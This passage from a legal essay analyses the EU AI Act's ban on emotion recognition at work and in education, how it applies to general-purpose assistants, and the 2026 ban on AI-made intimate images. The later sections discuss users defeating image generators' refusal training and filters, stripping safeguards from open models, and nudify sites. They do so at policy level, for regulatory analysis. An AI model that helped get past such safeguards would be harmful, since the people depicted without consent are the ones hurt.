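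EPIC wanted the Dutch authority to recognise no exception, or at most a very narrow one. It argued that safety does not require emotion recognition. To prevent drowsy driving, for example, laws can limit driving hours and require breaks, and existing technology can detect swerving and changes in steering. But fatigue is not an emotion under the Act, so removing the exception would not change the legal status of most drowsiness alarms.

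EPIC's argument works better against systems that detect anger or stress in drivers. Anger is an emotion, so an employer who installed a road-rage alarm would need the exception. The alternatives EPIC lists then matter under the Commission's test, because a sensor that detects swerving is less intrusive than a camera used to infer emotion from the driver's face.

A school's aggression detector is a harder case. Software that infers that a pupil is furious recognises an emotion, but preventing an assault protects life and health. A microphone that listens permanently in every corridor would probably exceed the Commission's limits on time and scale. Those limits are not in the article, so they narrow the loophole that Access Now saw in 2023 only if courts follow the Commission.

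Article 2(11) of the Act lets member states give workers more protection from employers' use of AI than the Act itself does. The Commission gives the example of a country that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Article 2(11) does not mention pupils or students.

### Testing a product against the ban

A compliance officer could put the conditions into this order:

1. Does the software report an emotion, or infer one on the way to its result? If it detects only a physical state or a visible expression, the ban does not apply.
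2. Does it work from biometric data, in the AI Act's sense?
3. Is the person whose emotion it infers a worker, a pupil or a student, or applying to become one?
4. If the software is meant for other people, can the operator avoid analysing workers and students as well?
5. Is there a medical or safety reason, and does the use stay within it?
6. Who supplied the software for that setting, and who used it there?

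The first five answers determine whether a practice breaches point (f), and the last determines who is responsible. The results below follow the Commission's reading.

| Case | Result under point (f) | Deciding question | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring call-centre staff for anger | Breach | 3 | Clear, apart from private training |
| Scoring their customers for anger | No breach | 3 | Clear |
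| Scoring both on one recording | Depends on whether the operator can leave staff out | 4 | Unsettled |
| Driver-fatigue alarm | No breach | 1 | Clear, unless it also infers emotions |
| Burnout detection for employees | Breach | 5 | Unsettled |
| Reading emotions in applicants' video interviews | Breach | 3 | Fairly clear, with help from Recital 44 |
| Monitoring students' attention | Breach if the software infers interest or attention | 1 | Unsettled at the edges |
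| Predicting resignation from facial expressions | Breach | 1 | Unsettled |

A practice that passes this test may still be unlawful. Emotion recognition on customers, for example, could meet the conditions of the bans on harmful manipulation or exploitation.

The Commission's guidance differs between examples on whether emotion recognition aimed at the public may also capture employees. A supermarket or bank may use cameras to look for suspicious customers "when it is ensured that no employees are being tracked". But a system for spotting aggression at a stadium is outside the ban even though it will sometimes analyse security staff, because they are not its main target. This holds only if the operator uses safeguards and employees suffer no adverse effects. The guidance treats voice analysis of emergency calls in the same way.

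A call centre would cite the emergency calls. But if its telephone system stores the customer's and the employee's voices separately, it can analyse the customer alone, and it could hardly call scoring its staff unavoidable. If the system mixes the voices, the call centre's position is better, as long as nobody keeps or uses the employees' scores.

Employees could still be at risk even if the software separates the voices and infers only customers' emotions. A manager could rank employees by how angry their customers sound at the end of a call. The clause does not address this, and the Commission's warning about adverse effects concerns systems that also capture employees' emotions.

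The Commission expressly rejects software that detects burnout or depression at work. This is understandable, because a screening tool would flag many healthy people. But the words "medical reasons" do not obviously exclude such software, since depression is an illness. The Commission states that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, so a vendor might argue that its product detects an illness from the voice and never infers sadness. The vendor could also obtain a CE mark and sell the product for an occupational physician to use with one patient at a time. That case looks much stronger than screening a workforce, because the Commission allows therapeutic use of such devices and puts doctors' examinations of their patients outside the ban.

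An applicant's enthusiasm or nervousness in a video interview counts as an emotion under the Commission's broad reading of the term. A vendor could respond to the ban by scoring lasting traits, such as conscientiousness, from the same video. Recital 18's examples of emotions are all passing states, so it is doubtful whether the ban covers a personality score that involves no inference about emotion.

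**Attention.** *Teaching without emotions*, a legal blog post, argues that the questions are most pressing in education because probabilistic claims about students' inner states directly affect their daily lives. The Commission treats inferring students' interest and attention as a breach, although neither is among Recital 18's examples. It permits eye tracking in an online exam to see where a student is looking, for instance to detect unauthorised material. A product that reports "eyes on the screen for 80% of the lesson" therefore has a fair chance of escaping the ban, while one that turns the same data into an engagement score does not, even though a teacher may treat the two numbers the same way.

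The Future of Privacy Forum gives resignation as an example of an intention at work. Software watches an employee's face in meetings and predicts that they will leave. If the software first infers dissatisfaction, the ban applies whether or not it covers intentions, because the software has inferred an emotion. The dispute over intentions matters when a vendor has trained a model directly on video and personnel records, with no emotion labels at any stage. The Commission would include that model in the ban, but on the literal text, the employer could argue that the model predicts what people will do, not what they feel.

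### Wording errors to avoid

The resignation case shows the problem with redescribing something a law has already defined. If the legislators had banned the use of "emotion recognition systems" at work and in education, the ban would have covered intentions and identification and excluded text analysis. Anyone who wanted a narrower or wider ban could have stated the difference explicitly.

The clause is hard to apply to customers and job applicants because it names a place, while the legislators were concerned about a relationship. The wording "emotions of workers, pupils, students and applicants for those positions" would specify who is protected, wherever they are. The Commission would then not have to explain why a shop is a workplace for the cashier but not for the shopper.

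A ban that protects only some of the people in a room needs a rule for software that captures everyone. For the call-centre recording, the rule could require the operator to leave out employees' voices where that is technically possible, and otherwise forbid storing their scores or using them in decisions. It should also state whether an employer may judge staff by their customers' emotions.

Burnout detection shows why an exception for medical or safety reasons also needs conditions. If only certified devices qualify and only a clinician may see the results, the article should include those requirements. An employer who buys a "well-being" product then has to meet a legal test, and a physician can tell in advance what is allowed.

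When the legislators excluded fatigue detection from the definition, they also removed any limit on its use. A safer text would permit fatigue detection to prevent accidents but forbid employers from using the scores in appraisals.

Attention monitoring is the hardest to fix by better wording, because the vendor chooses what to call the output. A drafter could forbid schools to assess students using automated measurements of their faces, voices or movements, whether or not the software names an emotion. That would cover the eyes-on-screen percentage. It would also stop a drama school from using such software to mark an actor's performance, and the drafter would have to decide whether to accept that.

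## Applying the ban to general-purpose models

A setting-based ban is easiest to apply when a supplier can see that its product is meant for a forbidden setting. The vendor of an attention monitor decides what its software will report, but the output of a general-purpose model depends on what the user asks for. The same model can summarise a meeting, translate it or guess which participant was bored, and its provider may never have described the last of these as an intended use. The model may have no connection to a forbidden setting until a manager asks it such a question.

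The European Commission's guidelines apply Article 5 to general-purpose systems as well as systems with an intended purpose, according to the law firm Covington. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that Article 5 prohibits practices rather than technologies, so it could also cover AI agents. For example, an agent told to prepare staff appraisals might analyse recordings of calls without being asked to.

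### One team call, two requests

Suppose a manager in Lyon records a video call with eight employees, gives the recording to a general-purpose assistant and asks who is disengaged. The assistant analyzes their faces and voices and names two people.

On the Commission's reading, this is a breach because faces and voices are biometric data, the eight people are at work, and the manager has no medical or safety reason. Disengagement is not among the Act's examples of emotions, but the Commission treats inferring students' interest and attention as a breach, and there is little reason to protect workers less. The company, as the deployer, is normally responsible for what its manager does. If it had forbidden such tools and the manager used a private account, the company could argue that the manager had acted outside its control. The Act's exemption for personal use would not help the manager,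 since judging staff is a professional activity.

The next week, the manager gives the assistant only a transcript and asks the same question. The assistant names the same two people because they gave one-word answers. This time nobody breaches the ban as the Commission interprets it. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that written text falls outside the ban even if it contains emotional language.

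Other laws still apply to the transcript, but their protection has more gaps. As Horiuchi explains, the GDPR covers profiling in general but gives special protection only to listed matters such as health or religion. Its rule on automated decisions applies to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The rule still applies if a manager approves the assistant's answer without really considering it, but probably not if the manager seriously weighs the answer against other evidence.

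The software can also remove the difference between the two requests. Some assistants convert speech to text and analyse only the words. If this one does, the first request was in effect a transcript request too, and the manager could not tell. Other models take in sound and images directly and may combine what people say with how they say it. EPIC lists the content of speech, tone, volume and vocal stress among the things audio analysis may use. A regulator would struggle to show which of these produced the two names.

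A transcript can also record vocal expressions, such as a sigh or a laugh. The Act exempts merely detecting obvious expressions, but not using them to infer an emotion. A regulator could therefore argue that the ban covers an assistant that infers boredom from a sigh noted in a transcript.

A manager could ask an assistant only how often each person smiled or looked away, which the ban does not cover, and then draw a conclusion from the answer without help. Unlike a fixed-purpose smile counter, the assistant might still offer that conclusion unprompted.

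### The consequences of leaving out text

There is good reason to exclude text from the ban, because a language model can hardly help with correspondence without inferring some emotion. An assistant that drafts an apology to an irritated colleague, for example, has to recognise the irritation. If the ban covered text, an employee who asked one whether the boss's message sounded cross might put the company in breach.

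But the exclusion gives employers an easy substitute. Any general-purpose model can read the emails, chat messages and transcripts that staff produce, so an employer needs no special product. A vendor can also redesign an existing product to transcribe each call, discard the sound and score the words. Such scores may be inaccurate, given the weak results from text so far, but managers can still act on them.

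Smartphone data, like text, is an alternative to cameras and microphones. Horiuchi cites Balliu and colleagues, who predicted changes in the severity of people's depression from data that their smartphones collected in the background. It is unclear whether the ban would cover this method, because the Act counts some behaviour, such as typing rhythm, as biometric data.

### When a provider sells the function

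Responsibility is clearest when a company builds a "team engagement" dashboard on somebody else's model and markets it to employers. If the dashboard infers emotions from video, the company breaches the ban by putting it on the market, even before any employer uses it. Covington notes that supplying a system through an API or the cloud counts as putting it on the market.

A reseller may be responsible too, even if it does not supply the system under its own name as a provider does. Article 5 refers only to acts, such as placing a system on the market. In *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, Evans and Nance conclude that the ban applies to anyone who performs those acts, whatever the branding, but they acknowledge that the guidelines do not settle this.

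It is less certain whether the ban applies to the company that developed the underlying model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines address general-purpose systems rather than models. A developer that sells only access to a model could argue that it supplied a component and that the dashboard company turned it into a prohibited system. That argument would be weaker if the developer had helped design the dashboard or advertised the model for this use.

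### When a deployer improvises with a prompt

The employer breaches the ban when the manager in Lyon uploads the recording, even though the manager bought no emotion-recognition product, because the Commission interprets "use" to include misuse. It is harder to determine whether the assistant's provider has also done something wrong.

In the Commission's view, as quoted by Covington, providers must not release systems "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), this means providers should exclude prohibited practices in their terms, give customers instructions on oversight, and build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as technical blocks or user controls. They should also keep checking their systems after release, though not to the point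 of generally monitoring what customers do. If they learn of misuse, for instance because the system runs on their own platform, they should take appropriate measures.

"Reasonably likely" is difficult to apply to a product with millions of users. Suppose that 10 million people use an assistant at work and one in 100,000 asks it to read colleagues' emotions from a recording. Any particular user is very unlikely to do so, yet 100 people will. If the phrase refers to a typical user, the provider has almost no risk of breaching the ban, but if it refers to whether anyone will misuse the product, every assistant that can interpret faces and voices meets the test from release.

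The Commission can hardly mean that all such assistants are illegal, so whether one is legal presumably depends on the provider's safeguards. But the guidelines do not specify how well those safeguards must work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines assign more responsibility to whoever is "best placed" to act. The employer is best placed to know why the manager wants the names, while the provider is best placed to make the assistant refuse. The expectation that providers have safeguards also comes from non-binding guidance, whereas legislators wrote a safeguards test into the 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images.

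Refusing every request to read emotions would block lawful uses, because an employer is allowed to make the same request about customers. Asking the user who is in the recording would work only if the user answered honestly. But a general-purpose model, unlike ordinary voice-analysis software, can use the content of the recording. If eight people discuss sales targets and holiday cover, they are almost certainly at work. A developer could train the model to refuse in such cases without having its staff inspect customers' files, which would respect the Commission's limit on monitoring. This safeguard would stop casual requests, though a determined manager could get around it by cutting out the revealing parts.

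### When another product does it on the side

The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function. Its examples are tools that transcribe meetings or monitor students during exams and can also detect emotions.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, and the Commission reads this definition into the ban. A vendor would therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover a transcriber that also detects emotions, because its purpose is to transcribe. *Teaching without emotions* supports a broader interpretation for schools and universities, under which the ban may apply whenever a system processes biometric data in a way that leads to automated assessments of emotions. This interpretation is more convincing, for workplaces too, because a product can have two purposes and a vendor could otherwise make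 any emotion detector lawful by adding a transcript.

The case for banning AI uses by setting is less convincing when nobody planned the function. For example, an assistant might summarise a meeting and remark that one participant sounded frustrated. The employer did not ask for this and the provider did not advertise it, but the system has inferred a worker's emotion from their voice. An authority might sensibly ask whether the employer kept or used the remark, although the ban contains no such condition.

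The problem can arise even less obviously when a voice assistant replies more gently to an employee who sounds upset, without displaying a label or telling the employer. The Commission accepts emotion recognition in personal training if the results cannot affect an employee's assessment, so it would probably accept this too. But the wording of the ban does not clearly allow either use.

The provider of a meeting transcriber has less excuse for allowing emotion detection at work than the provider of a general assistant, because it knows that most of its customers' meetings take place there. It could disable emotion detection for business customers, or base it on words alone. Two transcribers could then have identical "mood" columns, and the ban would cover only the one that uses tone of voice. A buyer would have to ask the vendor how the column works to find out whether the ban applies.

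*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) suggests that emotion forecasting could be used in a tutoring system to anticipate when a student will lose interest. In a school, the ban would not cover such a system if it relied only on what students wrote, but could if it used their voices.

### What the companies' own terms forbid

A provider can prohibit by contract uses that the law allows. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services to infer people's emotions at work or in education, unless this is necessary for medical or safety reasons. The settings and the exception closely follow the AI Act. On 29 January 2025, four days before the EU's ban took effect, OpenAI had revised its policies to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws.

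The private rule is broader than the EU's. It does not mention biometric data, so the manager would break it by using either the transcript or the recording. It also applies to customers everywhere, including those in countries with no such law. Another clause forbids evaluating or classifying individuals by their personal traits, which could cover a vendor that scores applicants' conscientiousness to avoid scoring their nervousness.

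Read literally, OpenAI's rule also forbids an employee from asking a model whether a colleague's email sounds annoyed. OpenAI is unlikely to close anyone's account over that. But when a rule covers so much harmless behaviour, customers have to guess which part the company will enforce.

OpenAI can cut off customers who break its policy or impose another penalty it chooses, and customers can appeal to the company. It may also exempt selected partners from certain restrictions, and it can change the policy without asking a legislature. Workers whose emotions are analysed are not parties to the contract, so they may have no way to enforce it.

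OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a notice to customers, mentions "certain technical safeguards" but does not describe them. It also tells customers that OpenAI expects them to comply with the law. The Commission asks for both contractual terms and safeguards, so a provider that relied only on its terms would be in a weak position.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which explains a 2025 revision, mentions continuing restrictions on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. That passage concerns law enforcement, so it does not settle what an employer may ask about a team call.

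To enforce a rule about settings, a provider needs to know the setting, and sometimes it can learn this from the contract. OpenAI's *Education terms* require teachers to use their accounts only for educational purposes, and Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* are an agreement with schools or the teachers they employ. American schools are outside the EU's ban, but these terms show that a provider can know what kind of institution it is serving. The provider still may not know whose emotions a customer is analysing. For example, a call centre's business account looks the same whether the voices belong to staff or callers.

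A provider could also require customers to declare their purpose. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring. Registration would identify a company that built an engagement dashboard, but not a manager who typed one question into a general assistant. Services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now need its prior approval. An application doesn't need approval merely because it has one of those models built in, though its developer may know the setting better than OpenAI does. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its provider normally sees neither the account nor the question.

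### Horiuchi's source-neutral proposal

Horiuchi, a researcher at Rikkyo University in Tokyo, proposed in August 2026 to remove the distinction between the recording and the transcript. The proposal starts from two cases in which an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. In one case the score comes from neural signals that a wearable device recorded, and in the other from the applicant's writing and online posts. Everything else is the same, including the score's range of accuracy, its format, the decision it informs and how long the employer keeps it.

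Some laws treat the two cases differently. California, for instance, gives neural data extra protection but excludes from that category anything inferred from non-neural information. The applicant faces the same employer with the same score in each case. Horiuchi therefore wants the law to apply whenever three conditions hold, whatever the source of the data:

1. Technology produces or substantially shapes a score, label, profile or similar output.
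2. Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends, intends or is psychologically disposed.
3. The output is linked, or could reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person.

An output still counts if it is inaccurate or if the vendor calls it "engagement" or "risk". Once these conditions are met, six more questions determine what follows. The table applies all seven questions to the team call.

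| Question | Effect of a "yes" | The team call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the three conditions hold? | The scheme applies | Yes, for both recording and transcript |
| 2. Does the system use the inference to intervene, without valid consent, in someone's body, treatment, communication or important choices? | Presumptive prohibition | No |
| 3. Is the practice hidden from the person? | Counts towards prohibition | Yes, if the team does not know |
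| 4. Does the inference inform a major decision, such as one about employment? | Tier 3; counts towards prohibition | Yes, if it affects someone's job or promotion |
| 5. Would refusal cost the person something important, with no equivalent alternative? | Tier 3; counts towards prohibition | Yes, if refusing would endanger the job |
| 6. Is there a heightened risk, such as continuous monitoring or dependence on an institution? | At least Tier 2 | Probably, because employees depend on the employer |
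| 7. Could an intervention foreseeably cause a serious error that is hard to reverse? | At least Tier 3 | Unlikely |

The tiers set duties for practices that remain legal. Tier 1 requires basics such as notice, a limited purpose and a way to delete the data. Tier 2 adds evidence that the inference measures what it is supposed to measure, tests on different groups, and permission that people can renew or withdraw. Tier 3 requires validation for the actual use, independent review and a way to contest the result. If the inference informs a major decision, a human reviewer must have authority to depart from it. Few managers who improvise with a prompt could meet the Tier 3 duties, so in practice that tier would stop most of them.

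Apart from the interventions in question 2, Horiuchi would prohibit a practice only if it is hidden or coercive, concerns a "core attribute", and serves either a major decision or manipulation that exploits an inferred weakness. Core attributes include mental health, political or religious commitment, and intention, but not every momentary reaction. The prohibition is presumptive because a law could still allow narrow exceptions, though anyone who wants one would have to justify it.

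A lack of engagement in one meeting is probably not a core attribute, so the manager's question would fall into Tier 3 if it affected someone's job. If the manager secretly asked who intended to resign and used the answer to decide promotions, this would be presumptively prohibited, even with only a transcript. Horiuchi's scheme therefore covers much more than the EU's ban but usually has milder consequences. The request with the recording would remain illegal, because Horiuchi wants to keep stricter laws such as the EU's.

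The proposal also covers providers more fully. The provider of a general-purpose model would have to document the model's limits and support feasible safeguards, but would not have to validate every use that customers invent. It could not remove its duties by contract, and they would grow if it designed or marketed the function, knew of a specific foreseeable deployment, or controlled an important safeguard. These tests are easier to apply than "reasonably likely" because they mostly concern what the provider did and knew. The safeguard test is broad, though, because a company that hosts its own model nearly always controls some safeguards.

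### Would it cover ordinary communication?

A rule that covers text could extend to much of what people do with language models. Horiuchi anticipates this objection and excludes next-word prediction, personalisation based only on choices people have expressed, group results that nobody can link to individuals, and interpretation that people do without technical help. A spelling assistant is not covered unless someone turns its records into, for example, a personality profile.

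These exclusions work for a spelling assistant but less well for a meeting summary. Suppose the summary of the team call includes "Priya is worried about the deadline". Software wrote the sentence, which describes how someone feels and names her. All three conditions seem to hold, even if Priya told the meeting that she was worried. Because she depends on her employer, question 6 could put the summary in Tier 2, and someone would have to test the software on different groups of speakers, which is a heavy burden for a set of minutes. A drafter could reduce this burden by excluding reports of what people say about their own feelings, but many useful summaries also go slightly beyond people's words.

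Horiuchi also sees a danger that a law on "mental-state inference" might make weak science look official. The proposal therefore specifies that an inference is not valid just because the law covers it, and an employer or court may still have to reject it. Horiuchi acknowledges that the tiers are a legal design that nobody has tested in practice.

The alternative Horiuchi takes most seriously is to regulate only harmful activities. A law could forbid employers to base appraisals, promotions or dismissals on automated inferences about a worker's mental state, whatever data the software used. It would apply to both the manager's recording and the transcript once the manager acted on the two names, and it would not affect Priya's deadline. Horiuchi objects that such a rule does too little before the decision, when a score may already have reached other people without any record of how the software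 produced it. This is a good reason to regulate scores that employers store and share, but a weaker reason to regulate a single answer in a chat window.

A breach of the activity rule would be harder to prove, because the manager could argue that the two names were one factor among many, a defence Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius foresaw. The EU's ban on the inference itself avoids that dispute, but the Commission reads the ban as covering only software that works from something like a face or a voice.

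## Banning an output and requiring safeguards: the 2026 rule on AI-made intimate images

In 2026 the EU added two output bans to Article 5, one on non-consensual intimate images and one on child sexual abuse material. Both apply regardless of the setting or the type of data, whether a company runs the system in a school or a film studio, and whether the system starts from a photograph or a typed description.

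Many general-purpose image generators could produce a nude of a real person without safeguards. The legislators did not want to ban image generators, so they made a provider's liability depend partly on its safeguards.

### From Grok to the deal of 7 May

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (Mondaq, 2026) without any new prohibitions. Spain then asked for one. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document that collects remarks from 21 governments, Spain cited the mass spread of non-consensual intimate content made with xAI's chatbot Grok. It called its request a "red line" and dated the episode to December 2024, apparently a slip for December 2025.

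Several governments shared Spain's aim but worried about the consequences. Finland and Belgium did not want new prohibitions to delay the law, which had to pass before August 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements due to begin then. Belgium was also waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess Spain's proposal. But the deadline may have helped Spain, because governments that needed the postponement had a reason to settle Spain's demand quickly.

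Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU laws. France thought those laws left a gap, because criminal law mostly intervenes after the harm, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, deals with spreading intimate images rather than generating them. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, supports France on this point. It argues that EU rules act too late, rely on victims to find and report the images, and set platforms no fixed deadline for removing them.

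The Council adopted its position on 13 March, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026), and Parliament voted on its own position, which also contained a ban, on 26 March. Negotiators agreed on the final text on 7 May, according to Amnesty International's *EU* (2026). In that statement, Amnesty and eight other organisations urged legislators to reject the whole Omnibus for weakening the AI Act. The ban itself was less controversial, and the consumer organisation BEUC cautiously welcomed it in *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed*.

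### What the governments' drafts would have covered

France and Spain each suggested wording in February, and they disagreed about how closely a system must be connected to the images.

| | Spain's draft | France's draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Realistic content that shows identifiable people in intimate, sexual or "otherwise private" contexts | Sexually explicit content; child sexual abuse material | Realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity; child sexual abuse material |
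| Consent (adults) | Explicit | Not defined | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit |
| Connection to the system | Creating a false appearance is the system's "objective, or the effect" | The system is "designed to" produce the content | The output is the intended purpose, or is foreseeable and reproducible and adequate safeguards are missing |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No test | No test |

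France's draft would have covered an app that advertises undressing people, but probably not Grok, the product that prompted Spain's request, because xAI built it as a general chatbot. Spain's draft would have covered Grok, but also any image generator that somebody managed to trick once. Ireland, which supported a ban, asked for careful drafting to avoid such unintended consequences.

The final text is also better than Spain's draft in two other ways. The draft's phrase "otherwise private contexts" could have covered a fake photo of a minister having dinner at home. Its harm test would have let a provider blame whoever posted the image. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted the same dispute over the Act's bans on manipulation.

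In April, while negotiations continued, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch proposed a compromise. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) wanted to hold providers liable only if they lacked adequate safeguards, and to judge systems by their functions, possible applications, objectives and training data. The enacted test is very similar. But Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann acknowledged that Parliament's and the Council's proposals already contained some of this wording, so the similarity is weak evidence that AlgorithmWatch influenced the result.

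### What counts as prohibited material

For depictions of adults, the ban covers images, video, audio and similar material. The depiction must be realistic, which the European Union's legislators explain in Recital 12 as a credible rendering of the person's face, voice or body. The scene can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's real one. The ban therefore covers a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon. It does not cover a cartoon or, however humiliating, a fake photo of a classmate in underwear if the intimate parts stay covered.

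Consent has to be for the particular generation or manipulation. Posing nude for a photographer, for example, does not count as consent to an AI-made sex video.

Editing an existing intimate image breaches the ban only if it exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity. The recital gives changing the background as an example of a permitted edit. This makes sense for a photographer's retouching, but someone could also change the background of a stolen nude photo from the victim's bedroom to her office without breaching Article 5.

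Recital 12 lets medical professionals use such systems to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. The article contains no such exception, so a hospital would rely on the recital alone.

The ban on child sexual abuse material uses the definitions in a 2011 EU directive. It applies regardless of consent and covers wholly synthetic material. The only exception is for people who have a "without right" defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

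### The tests for providers and deployers

Article 5(1a) of the AI Act gives two ways in which a provider can breach either ban. One is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material. The other applies to systems with a different purpose and requires all of the following:

1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
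2. Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The word "reproducible" protects a provider if its system produces a single freak image that nobody can obtain again, but not if users are sharing a trick on a forum and the trick usually works.

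According to Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to produce such material. A model that can draw human anatomy and copy a face from a photograph has most of what it needs to make a fake nude, but medical simulations and virtual clothes fitting need the same abilities. A provider becomes liable when it supplies the system without adequate safeguards. A capability threshold, by contrast, imposes duties on a developer based on what its model can do, regardless of the safeguards already in place.

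A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a generator without safeguards to draw furniture does not breach the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. If the agency instead gets around a generator's strong safeguards to make a nude image of a real actress, it breaches the ban, although the provider may have done nothing wrong.

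Because private users are not deployers, a teenager who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo may be committing a crime under national law but does not breach Article 5. The ban can address this kind of abuse only by restricting the provider.

### A dedicated "nudify" app

The law prohibits using AI to undress people in photographs only when they have not consented, so even an app that openly advertises this use can claim that it serves people who agree. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. Their main precaution appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had obtained consent. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

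Even if a court accepted the claim about consenting customers, the operator would still have to pass the safeguards test. Under Recital 12, an app of this kind should have means for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". A box ticked by whoever uploads the photo does not show that the person in it consented. A lawful app would need a much stronger safeguard, such as a live check that the person in the photo is the one giving consent.

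To avoid undressing a real person, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. This suggests that the sites do little checking, but it does not prove a breach, because the image showed no identifiable person. An operator could also say that its software had recognised the image as synthetic.

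Mantzarlis suggests a legally protected testing scheme that uses real photos donated for the purpose. The resulting nudes would be lawful because the donors had consented, but the tester could withhold proof of consent from the site. If the site generated the images anyway, that would show it does not check for consent.

The ban does not clearly cover the businesses that lead users to these apps. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 of them, including 46 women, were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of only eight of them were online at the time. Twenty-two members had pages on "gateway" sites, which link to an AI tool from a page with the person's name and biography or portrait. Such pages are not AI systems, but Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover them.

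For app stores and search engines, the Commission is using the DSA instead. Its press release *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta.

### A general image generator with filters

Suppose a company runs a general image generator on its own website. It has trained the model to refuse requests for nudes of real people, and a second program checks each picture before the user sees it. Producing such nudes is not the generator's purpose, so the company's liability depends on whether these measures are good enough.

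Recital 12 lists refusal training and output filters among the suitable measures, along with cleaning the training data, detecting abuse and responding to reports. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. The article is stricter, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. If users make a million attempts and the filters stop 99.9% of them, 1,000 images get through. The company could argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood, while a victim's lawyer could argue that a system that produces 1,000 such images does not reliably prevent them.

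Perfect prevention is probably impossible. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann point out that users discuss ways around safeguards in online forums, and they wanted to exempt systems that people can bypass only "with considerable effort". The legislators instead drew the line at technical modification. Someone who spends a weekend finding a prompt that defeats the filters has made a considerable effort but has not modified the system, so the company's safeguards have to deal with that method if the company could have foreseen it.

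The company also has to correct misuse once people observe or report it. A generator could therefore be lawful at launch and become unlawful later if the company doesn't fix a known way to misuse it. This matters in cases like Grok's, where the provider can see the images spreading.

### An open model whose filters users remove

When a developer publishes a model for download, users can run it on their own computers and remove its protections. Whether the developer is liable depends largely on how hard that is. Retraining the model on thousands of nude photographs is probably a significant technical modification, but switching off a filter in a settings file hardly is, and the developer should have expected it. A common case that is harder to judge falls in between, where one person retrains the model and shares the result as a small add-on that everyone else installs in a minute.

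A developer who wants to be safe has a reason to build protection into the model, for example by removing nude images from the training data, because users cannot simply switch that protection off. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Recital 12 accounts for this by requiring corrective measures to be reasonable given how the developer released the system, citing open-source releases as an example.

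Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that a third party that strips out a model's safeguards and builds its own application should be liable. The enacted test mostly has this effect, because whoever offers the stripped version as a new system becomes its provider. According to Mantzarlis, at least two of the nudify sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators are responsible for their sites whichever model they use. Whether Alibaba is also responsible would depend on how much the operators had to change the model, and Alibaba could also argue that it published a model rather than a system.

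If someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it only at home, nobody may be liable under Article 5, because the user is not a deployer and the developer may have had adequate safeguards. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models too, but a law aimed at suppliers and professional users can do little about what people do on their own computers.

### How much is "reasonable and adequate"?

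The obvious criticism of the safeguards test is that its central terms are vague. They do not specify how many prohibited images are too many, how quickly a provider must fix a reported workaround, or whether a developer with five employees needs the same filters as Google. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that is adequate today may be inadequate in two years.

More precise wording would have had drawbacks too. A rule that tolerated no prohibited images could have made every capable image generator illegal, and a fixed list of techniques would soon have become outdated. The flexible wording also helped the legislators defend the bans' restrictions on freedom of expression and business. In Recital 14 they call these restrictions proportionate, partly because providers of general systems need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

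The European Commission published draft guidelines to fill in the details on 2 December 2026, the day the bans took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Providers will therefore have to comply for more than five weeks before the Commission can finish the guidelines, and the final version will not bind the courts. The guidelines would help most if they set out a repeatable test, with a standard set of attempts to defeat the safeguards, a success rate that counts as too high, and a deadline for corrections.

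### An emotion ban on the same pattern

A drafter could apply this structure to emotion recognition. A provider would breach the ban if its system was intended to infer workers' or students' emotions, or if the system lacked adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly make it do so. A deployer would breach the ban if it used a system for that purpose.

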